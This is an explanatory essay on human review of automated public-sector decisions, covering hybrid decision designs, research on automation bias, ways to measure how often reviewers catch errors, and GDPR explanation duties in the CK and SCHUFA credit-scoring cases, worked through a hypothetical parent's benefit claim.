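These national rules assume that people are entitled to have a person decide at least some matters. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested that assumption in a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*. Huq considered whether such a right would make decisions more accurate across the population, protect people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, ensure that the state treats them as individuals, or prevent harm to others. Huq concluded that none of these justifies a general right. People make mistakes and hide their reasons too, so Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce.

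A program is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives 100 children a 70% chance of recovering within a year, about 70 of them should recover in that time. Parent A has a strong interest in good calibration, because a badly calibrated program could wrongly refuse hundreds of families. But as with the test results in the *Tameside* example, evidence that a program is reliable cannot replace the legal explanation.

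In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl also criticises the right, but draws a different conclusion. He examines the aims behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and finds that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency instead, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". For a municipality, this could mean involving parents and doctors in designing the program, giving applicants a real chance to contest the result, and giving someone the power to switch the program off.

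A third proposal comes from an essay on credit decisions. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) suggests that the UK adopt a right to reasons for every refusal, whether a person, a program or both made the decision. The right would be based on American adverse-action notices, and the essay argues that lenders who must explain refusals will be less inclined to discriminate. It would also prevent cases where a borrower is told less because the lender added a human reviewer.

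The critics have the stronger argument about bound decisions. A person who checks arithmetic adds little accuracy, and a taxpayer who wants to speak to someone can do so without that person having decided the case. Their argument is weaker for a judgement about a child's illness. A parent may be able to describe something that the forms don't cover, but this helps only if the person listening can change the result. Article 22 has not reliably secured such a conversation, which is a reason to improve the human's role in these cases rather than abolish it.

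### Three kinds of hybrid decision

Hybrid decisions suit large groups of similar cases that still need judgement, such as claims for lost earnings. A program can draft each decision from past ones, and a caseworker can check the draft against the file. The reasons then come from both the program and the caseworker, so they depend heavily on how the two interact.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify these interactions with an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause and ask an outside source for an answer. Here the outside source is a person. The researchers call a question "real" only if different answers can lead to different possible results, and they do not count the power to stop the machine as a result. They then distinguish three arrangements:

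- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real questions. The person can stop the process but cannot change its result.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine works alone and then asks one real question, and the person's answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine and the person take turns, and the machine may ask any number of real questions along the way.

A navigation program, for example, can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver by asking about preferences such as speed and fuel stops. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish over a million routes, far too many for a driver to choose from in a list.

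Human review is trivial monitoring if Parent A's caseworker can only approve "not serious" or halt the process. It becomes endpoint action if the caseworker can enter a different answer. In an involved interaction, the program might first ask how the child manages at school, then what help the child needs at home, using each answer to choose the next question.

Each arrangement tends to fail in a different way. Someone who only monitors tends to get tired or trust the machine too much. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not warn the employee until 0.2 seconds before it. Endpoint action depends on a single judgement, which a confusing screen or personal bias can distort, and there is no later check to catch the error. An involved interaction can tire people, and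 it may look more thorough than it is if their many answers barely affect the result.

Chiodo and colleagues believe that current law generally treats endpoint action as sufficient and should encourage involved interaction. They accept that this brings what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility. Each query from the machine reveals something about what it is doing, so a long exchange splits one large black box into several smaller ones. But the more the person's and the machine's contributions depend on each other, the harder it is to tell which caused a mistake. With endpoint action, it is easy to see what the person decided, but the machine's earlier work remains hidden.

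The trade-off probably matters less to Parent A than to the caseworker. The municipality is responsible for the refusal no matter how many questions the program asked, so Parent A knows whom to challenge. The caseworker may need to show that a mistake was not theirs. After the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, although the company's software and safety culture had also contributed to the crash. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the human a scapegoat in this way.

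The trade-off also depends on the software. If the program follows written rules, the municipality can change one answer and rerun the case to see whether the result changes. It can run the same test on a neural network, but the effect of one answer may depend on all the others in ways that nobody can summarize. The extra explainability is also mostly causal. A record of twelve questions and answers shows how the process went, but someone still has to connect the answers to the legal meaning of "serious".

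### The Copenhagen designs

Olsen and colleagues propose two ways of organizing hybrid decisions, both meant to stop a drafting program from keeping administrative practice fixed. If an authority keeps training its program on new decisions that the program mostly drafted, the program will learn from its own output. If the authority stops training it, every draft will reflect an increasingly old set of cases.

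The first design splits the drafting at random:

1. The authority sends, say, 80% of cases to the program and 20% to caseworkers, who write their drafts from scratch.
2. A caseworker finishes and signs every decision, whichever way the draft came about.
3. The authority regularly retrains the program on all the final decisions.

With 10,000 cases a year, the program drafts 8,000 decisions and people draft 2,000. At least a fifth of the new training material therefore starts with a person's own assessment, so a new understanding of an illness can reach the program. This protection is incomplete because caseworkers look for precedents when they draft, and after a few years most of the precedents they find will have begun as the program's drafts.

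The random split is also useful as an experiment, since the two groups of cases should be alike apart from the drafting. Suppose 42% of the machine-drafted cases end in refusal, compared with 38% of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.4 percentage points, so the drafts are probably influencing the people who sign them. The refusal rates do not show which group received the better decisions.

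The second design is the "administrative Turing test". Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine without knowing which was which. If the judge could not tell them apart, the machine would have shown that it could think. The administrative version works like this:

1. For, say, 10% of cases, both a caseworker and the program write a draft.
2. The authority puts the drafts in a standard format, so that style does not give away who or what wrote them.
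3. An official reads both without knowing their source, chooses the more convincing one, finishes it and signs it. The 2019 paper gives this task to a caseworker, and the researchers later gave it to a senior official.
4. The final decision goes back into the program's training material.

Of 10,000 cases, 1,000 would receive two drafts, one written by a person and one by a machine. If the officials preferred the machine's draft in 460 of them, or 46%, the margin of error at the 95% level would be 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 43% and 49%. This would mean the officials found the two kinds of draft similarly persuasive but slightly preferred those written by people.

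This measures something different from Turing's test. If officials preferred the machine's draft in 900 cases, they could clearly tell the two kinds apart, but the authority would have little reason to reject the program for writing better letters. The paper gives no pass mark, so an authority should choose one before it sees the results.

A result of 46% also does not show that the reasons are true or the outcomes right. Both drafts may refuse a parent who qualifies, and the official will then choose whichever wrong draft is more convincing. The average can also hide serious weaknesses in some types of case. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases involve rare illnesses and officials prefer the machine's draft in only two of those. If they prefer it in 458 of the other 980, or 47%, the overall result is still 46%. To check whether the outcomes are right, the authority would need qualified people to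 decide a sample of cases from the files without seeing either draft.

The test may be most useful when the drafts disagree. If one grants Parent A's claim and the other refuses it, the official can't just approve a proposal and has to go back to the file to decide which draft is right. The authority should record these cases separately, because they show where the program and the caseworkers apply the law differently. The remaining 9,000 cases have no second draft, so officials can rubber-stamp them as easily as before.

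The design also needs a large caseload. A municipality with 100 claims a year would have ten double drafts. If officials preferred the machine's draft in five of them, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way. Several municipalities would have to pool their cases to learn much.

Olsen and colleagues would hide the source of the draft from the applicant as well as the official, though the applicant could still question the legal justification. That would be unlawful in France, where an authority must disclose that it used an algorithm. Hiding the source from the official is more defensible, but only while they compare the drafts. They should learn which draft came from the program before signing, since they may need to check the data behind it. The authority could reveal the source once the official has recorded a choice and the reasons for it.

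### Dividing Parent A's claim

Olsen and colleagues observe that a single case usually contains several smaller decisions. These decisions need not all use the same model. Parent A's municipality could divide the claim as follows.

| Question under section 87 | Suitable model | Source of the reasons | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the child under 18? | Fully automated | Date of birth and the age limit | An incorrect register entry |
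| Is the illness serious? | Human-only for rare illnesses; otherwise a draft that a caseworker tests against the file | The caseworker's assessment of the child's daily life | The caseworker adopts the draft and looks for reasons afterwards |
| Will it last long enough? | Hybrid, if the program forecasts better than doctors; otherwise human-only | The doctor's forecast, and the program's if the caseworker uses it | The caseworker treats an average as evidence about this child |
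| Is care at home necessary, and is it best for this parent to provide it? | Human-only | What the family, doctors and school report | Facts that nobody asked about |
| How much should the municipality pay? | Fully automated | Previous income, the ceiling and the calculation | The same error in every payment |

If the program finds that the child is already 18 and automatically sends a refusal, the decision is legally fully automated, even though a caseworker would have judged the illness if the claim had got that far. Unless a statute permits such refusals, the municipality should let the program pass claims on to the next question but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. For a refusal based on age, the caseworker can check the date of birth in a few seconds and correct it if the register is wrong.

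## Setting up the review so that the reviewer has reasons to give

To check a draft that calls the illness of Parent A's child "not serious", the caseworker has to read the file and form an opinion, which is harder than agreeing. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A municipality controls much of how these are set up. If it sets up the review badly, the caseworker will miss errors and have no reasons of their own to put in the letter.

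### How often reviewers catch errors

The closest experiment to reviewing a drafted refusal comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics adds. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

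In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), twenty physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The sample is small, but the physicians were experts doing a familiar task. Omissions are a particular danger in a refusal, because a letter that ignores the doctor's statement can read just as well as one that discusses it.

Some errors are much easier to see than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the answers themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognize without understanding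 the rules for the task. A wrong draft in Parent A's case would probably contain this last kind of error, with every fact about the child correct but the legal test misapplied.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, perhaps because money doesn't help people catch errors they don't understand.

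Reviewers also approve faulty requests when no software is involved. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The court rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

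Staff in offices that use software vary widely in how often they accept its output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 18% covers only the high-risk group and the 3.2% covers every classification. By contrast, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI had drafted for them. Some of the unused drafts were for messages that nobody answered, so not all of them were rejected.

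People can also be too suspicious of advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice. Professional experience may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. That is encouraging for caseworkers, though the physicians' results suggest that expertise alone does not prevent the bias.

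### What an explanation on the screen does

Research gives little support to the common hope that an on-screen explanation will help reviewers notice bad output. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, and evidence that a language model's explanation of its answer may not match what produced the answer. Researchers at ZEW, a German economic research institute, reported in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

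One likely reason is that such explanations give the reviewer nothing to check. If the screen lists "school attendance" as a major factor in a refusal, the caseworker learns something about the program but not whether the child goes to school. The caseworker can check a quotation from the school's report by opening the report and reading the next paragraph.

Worledge and colleagues built their assistant on this idea. It looks for relevant quotations and tables in the case file, confirms that each one appears there, and then drafts a recommendation from them. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. The benefit was largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, those with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance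 of the debt.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but still accepted some that students working without it avoided. Nobody received recommendations without quotations, so the experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed. The questions were largely factual, such as whether the last payment was recent enough for the creditor to sue. A caseworker can verify a quotation about a child's hospital stays just as quickly, but still has to decide whether those stays make the illness serious.

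### Whether reviewers remove bias or add it

Lawmakers often expect reviewers to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others saw advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how the AI had graded each characteristic.

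The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, because participants' own preferences still influenced their choices.

Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they still let its discrimination through because they did not override it in the right cases. In follow-up interviews, they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

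A field trial in American child protection had a much better result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would later place the child in foster care. In that group, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores.

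The teams did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse on its own. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, talked each case through and wrote notes as they went. Judging by their notes, the score seems to have freed them to discuss what had changed in the family instead of searching its history. The trial did not test these features separately, so nobody knows which mattered most.

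In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of similar meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Across 207 reports, they found only two decisions that caseworkers changed because of a high score. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that it gave too much weight to old records or missed the context. Someone could write down and test these reasons. But a team can give the same reasons for dismissing a correct score, and Eiermann and colleagues describe the caseworkers as rationalizing their disagreement with the scores.

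### The argument over relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public should review that justification. A policy brief from ZEW (2023) similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails.

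Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the mistake to how lawmakers divide work between people and software. Engineers used to list what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. A lawmaker who thinks this way adds a person because software misses context that people understand. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, because adding a person also changes that person's job. A caseworker who used to investigate claims now has to stay alert while approving hundreds of drafts, and people are bad at sustained vigilance. The result can be "the worst of both worlds", with the delays of human work and the rigidity of software.

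They recommend that the law regulate the whole system and state what the person is there to do. The possible roles include correcting errors, giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. Each role needs different support. To correct errors, a person must know where the program tends to fail, and to give reasons, they need the file, enough time to read it and the power to decide otherwise. A municipality that wants Parent A's caseworker to correct errors and give reasons has to provide all of this.

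Austin Clyde goes further in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021), arguing that an organization with enough staff to review each decision and justify it as their own would not need the automation. This is too strong where checking is quicker than deciding from scratch, as it was for the law students, but it is a good objection where checking is slow. Physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would need to write the messages themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A municipality should compare how long its staff take to edit drafts and to write from scratch before it buys a drafting program.

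In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) worry more about powerful reviewers than weak ones. If an employment service chooses a program to direct training towards disadvantaged job seekers, its advisers can undermine that aim by changing individual recommendations. The researchers' simulation suggests that even a limited number of changes can have a large effect. The researchers want reviewers to know the policy's aims and the limits of their own role.

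The child-protection trial is the best evidence against the view that human review can't work. It is still consistent with Green's argument, because he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence.

### From the file to a written ground

Usually the program gives its answer first, and the official then confirms or changes it. Agudo and colleagues tested whether reversing that order helps. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants each on the basis of witness statements. One group saw a supposed AI's assessment before judging, and the other judged first. The AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Over two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgement. The participants were not officials, and each judged only one case with wrong advice in the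 first experiment, so it is uncertain how much judging first would help in a real office.

The benefit to the reasons given in Parent A's letter is easier to see. If the caseworker records a provisional answer and the main facts behind it before opening the draft, those grounds cannot have come from the program. If the draft then changes the caseworker's mind, the record shows what changed it. Recording the answer first takes time, so the municipality might require it only for questions of judgement, such as whether the illness is serious.

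A warning takes less effort to set up but helps much less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an image-classification experiment in which people whose AI gave wrong advice on certain images misclassified 35% of those images. People given the same advice after a warning that the AI could be wrong still misclassified 32%. People without AI misclassified 4%.

When the caseworker opens the program's output, it should contain evidence as well as a score. For Parent A, that means passages from the doctor's letter and the school's report, with links to the pages, including passages that count against the proposed answer. The caseworker also needs a list of every document in the file, because quotations don't show what the program left out. Adding another program to look for omissions may not help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy for language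 models that overlook omissions in medical notes, and none made the models detect omissions well enough to use.

The caseworker should then write down a reason for the decision, whether or not it agrees with the draft. The UK Home Office requires reasons only when officials reject a recommendation from IPIC, a tool that proposes immigration enforcement action. They must explain a rejection in writing and tick boxes, but can accept a recommendation with a single click, according to EIN, a British immigration law information service. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, adds that officials have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The Home Office told the ICO that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. But a solicitor quoted by Privacy International says that officials sometimes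 accept recommendations without giving any reasons, which would leave no reasons for the decision in the record.

Reviewers' answers are also influenced by whether one answer takes more work than the other. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants flagged fewer errors, but they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy did not fall. But a municipality may care more about one kind of mistake than the other, and if only disagreement takes extra work, its reviewers will let more wrong refusals through.

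When a form asks for a reason, reviewers may write stock phrases. Asking for one fact about the particular child and the strongest fact on the other side helps prevent this. An invented note for Parent A might read: "I agree with the refusal. The child attends school four days in five and needs help only with evening medicine. On the other side, the child has had two hospital stays since January, both under three days." The caseworker can base the letter on this note, and an appeal reviewer can dispute it. If the same sentence appears in 30 files, a manager should find out why.

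None of this helps with drafts that never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on how the system selects outputs for review. An authority that reviews only the cases its software flags will miss whatever the software cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25.

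### An invented week of 1,000 drafts

In this invented example, a benefits office uses a program to draft 1,000 decisions a week, 80 of which are wrong. The reviewers change 12 drafts, of which 9 were wrong and 3 were right.

The override rate is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong drafts that the reviewers correct, is 9 ÷ 80, or about 11%. The other 71 wrong drafts go out signed. If the reviewers' changes to 3 correct drafts made those wrong too, the office sends 74 wrong decisions.

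All three offices below have the same override rate of 1.2%. The table assumes that changing a wrong draft always corrects it and changing a correct draft always makes it wrong.

| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Catch rate | Wrong decisions sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80 | 9 | 3 | 11% | 74 |
| Better program, perfect reviewers | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
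| Same program, hopeless reviewers | 80 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 92 |

Ordering reviewers to override more drafts could lead to more wrong decisions. If they met a target of 80 changes a week by changing drafts at random, they would correct about 6 wrong drafts and introduce errors into about 74 right ones, roughly doubling the number of wrong decisions.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The manager in the example doesn't know that 80 drafts are wrong, but could estimate the number by mixing in drafts with known errors. Suppose the office takes 40 closed cases, puts an error into each draft, and adds the drafts to the week's work without sending anything to the families. If the reviewers catch 5 of the 40, their catch rate is about 12.5%. They also corrected 9 real errors, and if those are 12.5% of the total, there were about 72 wrong drafts, which is close to the actual 80. But with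 only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 26%, so the office would have to combine results from many weeks.

The method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the office planted mistyped amounts, its reviewers might catch most of them, as Beck's participants did, and still miss most refusals that misapply the law. For cases like Parent A's, better planted errors would be a refusal that relies on an outdated hospital report, or one that treats the lack of a diagnosis as decisive.

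A planted error also has to be clearly an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a reviewer was biased requires knowing the unbiased answer, and people may disagree about what that is. A borderline case of a serious illness would therefore make a poor test, but the office could give such cases to several experienced caseworkers and compare their reasons. The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, and it should use the results to improve the process rather than to punish reviewers, because fear of punishment can make them less willing to depart from a draft.

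### Protecting time and authority

The invented office has five reviewers, who each have 30 hours a week for reviewing. Together they have 9,000 minutes, or 9 minutes for each of the 1,000 files. If reading a file properly takes 25 minutes, they can read 360. They can only sign the other 640, without any grounds of their own to put in the letter.

The office would need 25,000 minutes a week to read everything, the work of 14 reviewers. It could reduce this by sorting the files. If 400 of them involve only a calculation that someone can check in two minutes, the total falls to 15,800 minutes, or nine reviewers. If the office can afford only five, it has to process fewer cases or find a lawful way to decide some without review. The 40 planted drafts, at 25 minutes each, also take almost 17 hours, more than half of one reviewer's week.

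More time does not guarantee better review. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better once the analysis allowed for other differences. In the comparison with the Los Angeles court, law students without AI had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, and they correctly rejected 73% of the cases with fatal defects. The court's staff had about four minutes per case and had rejected none in the sample of 92. The checklist may have helped the students as much as the extra time did, and it costs far less.

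Reviewers with enough time still need to know when to depart from a draft. Written guidance can name facts that always require a fresh decision, such as a new medical report that the program has not processed. It should also cover what happens when a manager disagrees with a reviewer. If Parent A's caseworker wants to grant the claim and a team leader insists on refusing it, the refusal rests on the team leader's grounds, so the team leader should write them down and sign the decision. The caseworker cannot truthfully give reasons for a refusal they opposed.

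## Writing the explanation

Once the caseworker has recorded a genuine ground for refusing Parent A, someone has to explain it in a letter. Whoever makes the decision, the core of the letter is the legal condition the claim did not meet, the facts about the child, and how the two are connected. If a law also covers the software, the municipality may have to explain how the software used the family's data. European courts and regulators have worked out what that explanation must contain, mainly in disputes about credit scores.

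### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month after she failed an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case.

An Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. In the dispute that followed over what she should receive, the Administrative Court of Vienna considered that she was entitled to at least the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula for the score and the specific values the agency had assigned to her, according to a summary by CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking and financial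 law.

The EU's Court of Justice, which the Austrian court had asked for guidance, focused more on what CK could understand. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires the agency to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22* adds that the explanation must let her check whether the data are accurate and whether the agency processed them lawfully.

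Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step achieves this. Suppose a score combines 40 figures. An expert could use the formula to recalculate the score, but the customer would still not know which figures had lowered it. A full list of steps would be even harder to use, because she might have to search thousands of calculations to find one unpaid bill recorded against her by mistake.

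Simple formulas are different. A letter can explain Parent A's monthly payment completely by giving the previous income and the statutory ceiling.

### When a company calls its method secret

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. A company that considers some of the information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general exception for trade secrets. Section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act contained such an exception and was therefore incompatible with EU law, as datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes.

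On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same approach to SCHUFA, the German credit agency whose scores the EU court had treated as automated decisions in 2023. Four people had asked SCHUFA how it arrived at their scores. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man who received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him over twelve months. The table showed a rating from "++" to "–" for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. SCHUFA had given the same bank probabilities ranging from 2.13% to 22.43% that he would meet his obligations, and it did not explain why they varied.

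The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most. The Federal Court set this order aside, partly because it found the wording too vague. SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, but Rijo (2026) points out in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court, in its written reasons, rejected the general objection that explaining the scores would reveal a trade secret. If a score counts as an automated decision, SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weights the types of data against one another. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as the gap between 2.13% and 22.43%.

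A person has a right to this explanation only if the score had a real effect. They have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract came at around the same time. Courts then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. This greatly helps people who cannot see how a bank makes its decisions. Six higher regional courts had required them to show more.

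The explanation does not help someone who wants to check a score before applying for anything. Hubrig (2026) objects in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that the court has reduced a right of self-determination to a way to limit damage afterwards. The objection is strongest where SCHUFA's data are right but its weighting is unreasonable. People can find a wrong entry at any time by asking for a copy of their data, but they cannot discover an unreasonable weight until they have lost a loan or a flat.

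The Federal Court also held that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of how meaningful a score is or whether the model behind it is scientifically sound. The man could therefore learn exactly how SCHUFA arrived at 2.13% and still not know whether people with that figure usually pay their bills. The Dresden court must now rehear all four cases. They concern letters from 2023, and Germany has since adopted a new rule on scoring that takes effect on 20 November 2026.

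Regulators can also enforce the duty to explain. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Hesse's data protection commissioner must use supervisory powers to make SCHUFA comply.

### General and specific explanations

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on explaining fully automated decisions. The consultation closed on 26 May, but it does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft is still the most practical guide to what a regulator expects.

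It distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. Organizations should always give the general explanation, usually before they decide, for example when someone fills in an application form. It describes the process, the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. The specific explanation concerns one person's decision, and organizations give it on request. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, it must include:

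- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weights in this decision and any intermediate scores or categories
- the relationship between the data and the outcome.

The authority recommends writing the explanation in two layers. The first is a brief summary of the decision, what it means for the person, the data that mattered most and the person's rights. The second contains the details. Including the rights in the first layer makes sense, because nearly two in five people in a Dutch survey did not know they could ask for human intervention (PPC Land, 2026).

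The draft criticizes telling an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers saying that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most impact. Citing a ruling of the Amsterdam District Court, it also advises against the words "may", "could" and "possibly". This is good advice for describing what the program did, which the organization should know, but it should not lead a municipality to hide real uncertainty about a forecast. The municipality can state that uncertainty exactly, for example by writing that 8 in 10 such forecasts prove right.

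How much an organization can explain depends on its software. The Dutch authority places models on a spectrum, starting with those that people can follow directly, such as a small decision tree or a formula that prices houses in Groningen at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. The formula is easy to explain because equal changes in floor area produce equal changes in price, more space never lowers the price, and few factors interact. Large decision trees and regression models with many variables need extra techniques, which can also make some neural networks partly transparent. For models at the opaque end, the authority doubts that any existing technique explains an automated decision well enough. It therefore expects organizations to establish, before using a model, whether they will be able to explain its decisions.

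Like the EU court, the authority accepts that trade secrets can limit an explanation but not replace it. It takes the same view of the fear that applicants will "game" the system. An organization needs a concrete reason for leaving something out, and must tell the person that the explanation is limited and why. For example, a lender might withhold the exact weight of a fraud indicator but still disclose that a mismatch between two addresses counted against the applicant.

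### Dividing a score among its factors

The best-known technique for explaining complex models is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a program's output among its input features. It adapts a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. That method adds the players one at a time, measures how much each one changes the result, and averages each player's changes over every possible order.

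Suppose a program estimates how likely a claim like Parent A's is to end in refusal, using only the child's school attendance and the parent's income. Parent A's child attends four days in five, and Parent A earned 40,000 kroner a month. The reference case is a child who attends half the time and a parent who earned 30,000. The program gives these estimates:

| Attendance | Income | Estimated chance of refusal |
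|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 30,000 | 40% |
| Four days in five | 30,000 | 50% |
| Half the time | 40,000 | 60% |
| Four days in five | 40,000 | 80% |

SHAP divides the 40-percentage-point difference between the reference case and Parent A's into contributions from attendance and income. If attendance changes first, it adds 10 points, and income then adds 30. If income changes first, it adds 20 points, and attendance then adds 20. The SHAP value is the average over the two orders, which is 15 points for attendance and 25 for income.

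Ten features can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so the software takes shortcuts or estimates the averages. It also usually compares a case with many reference cases instead of one.

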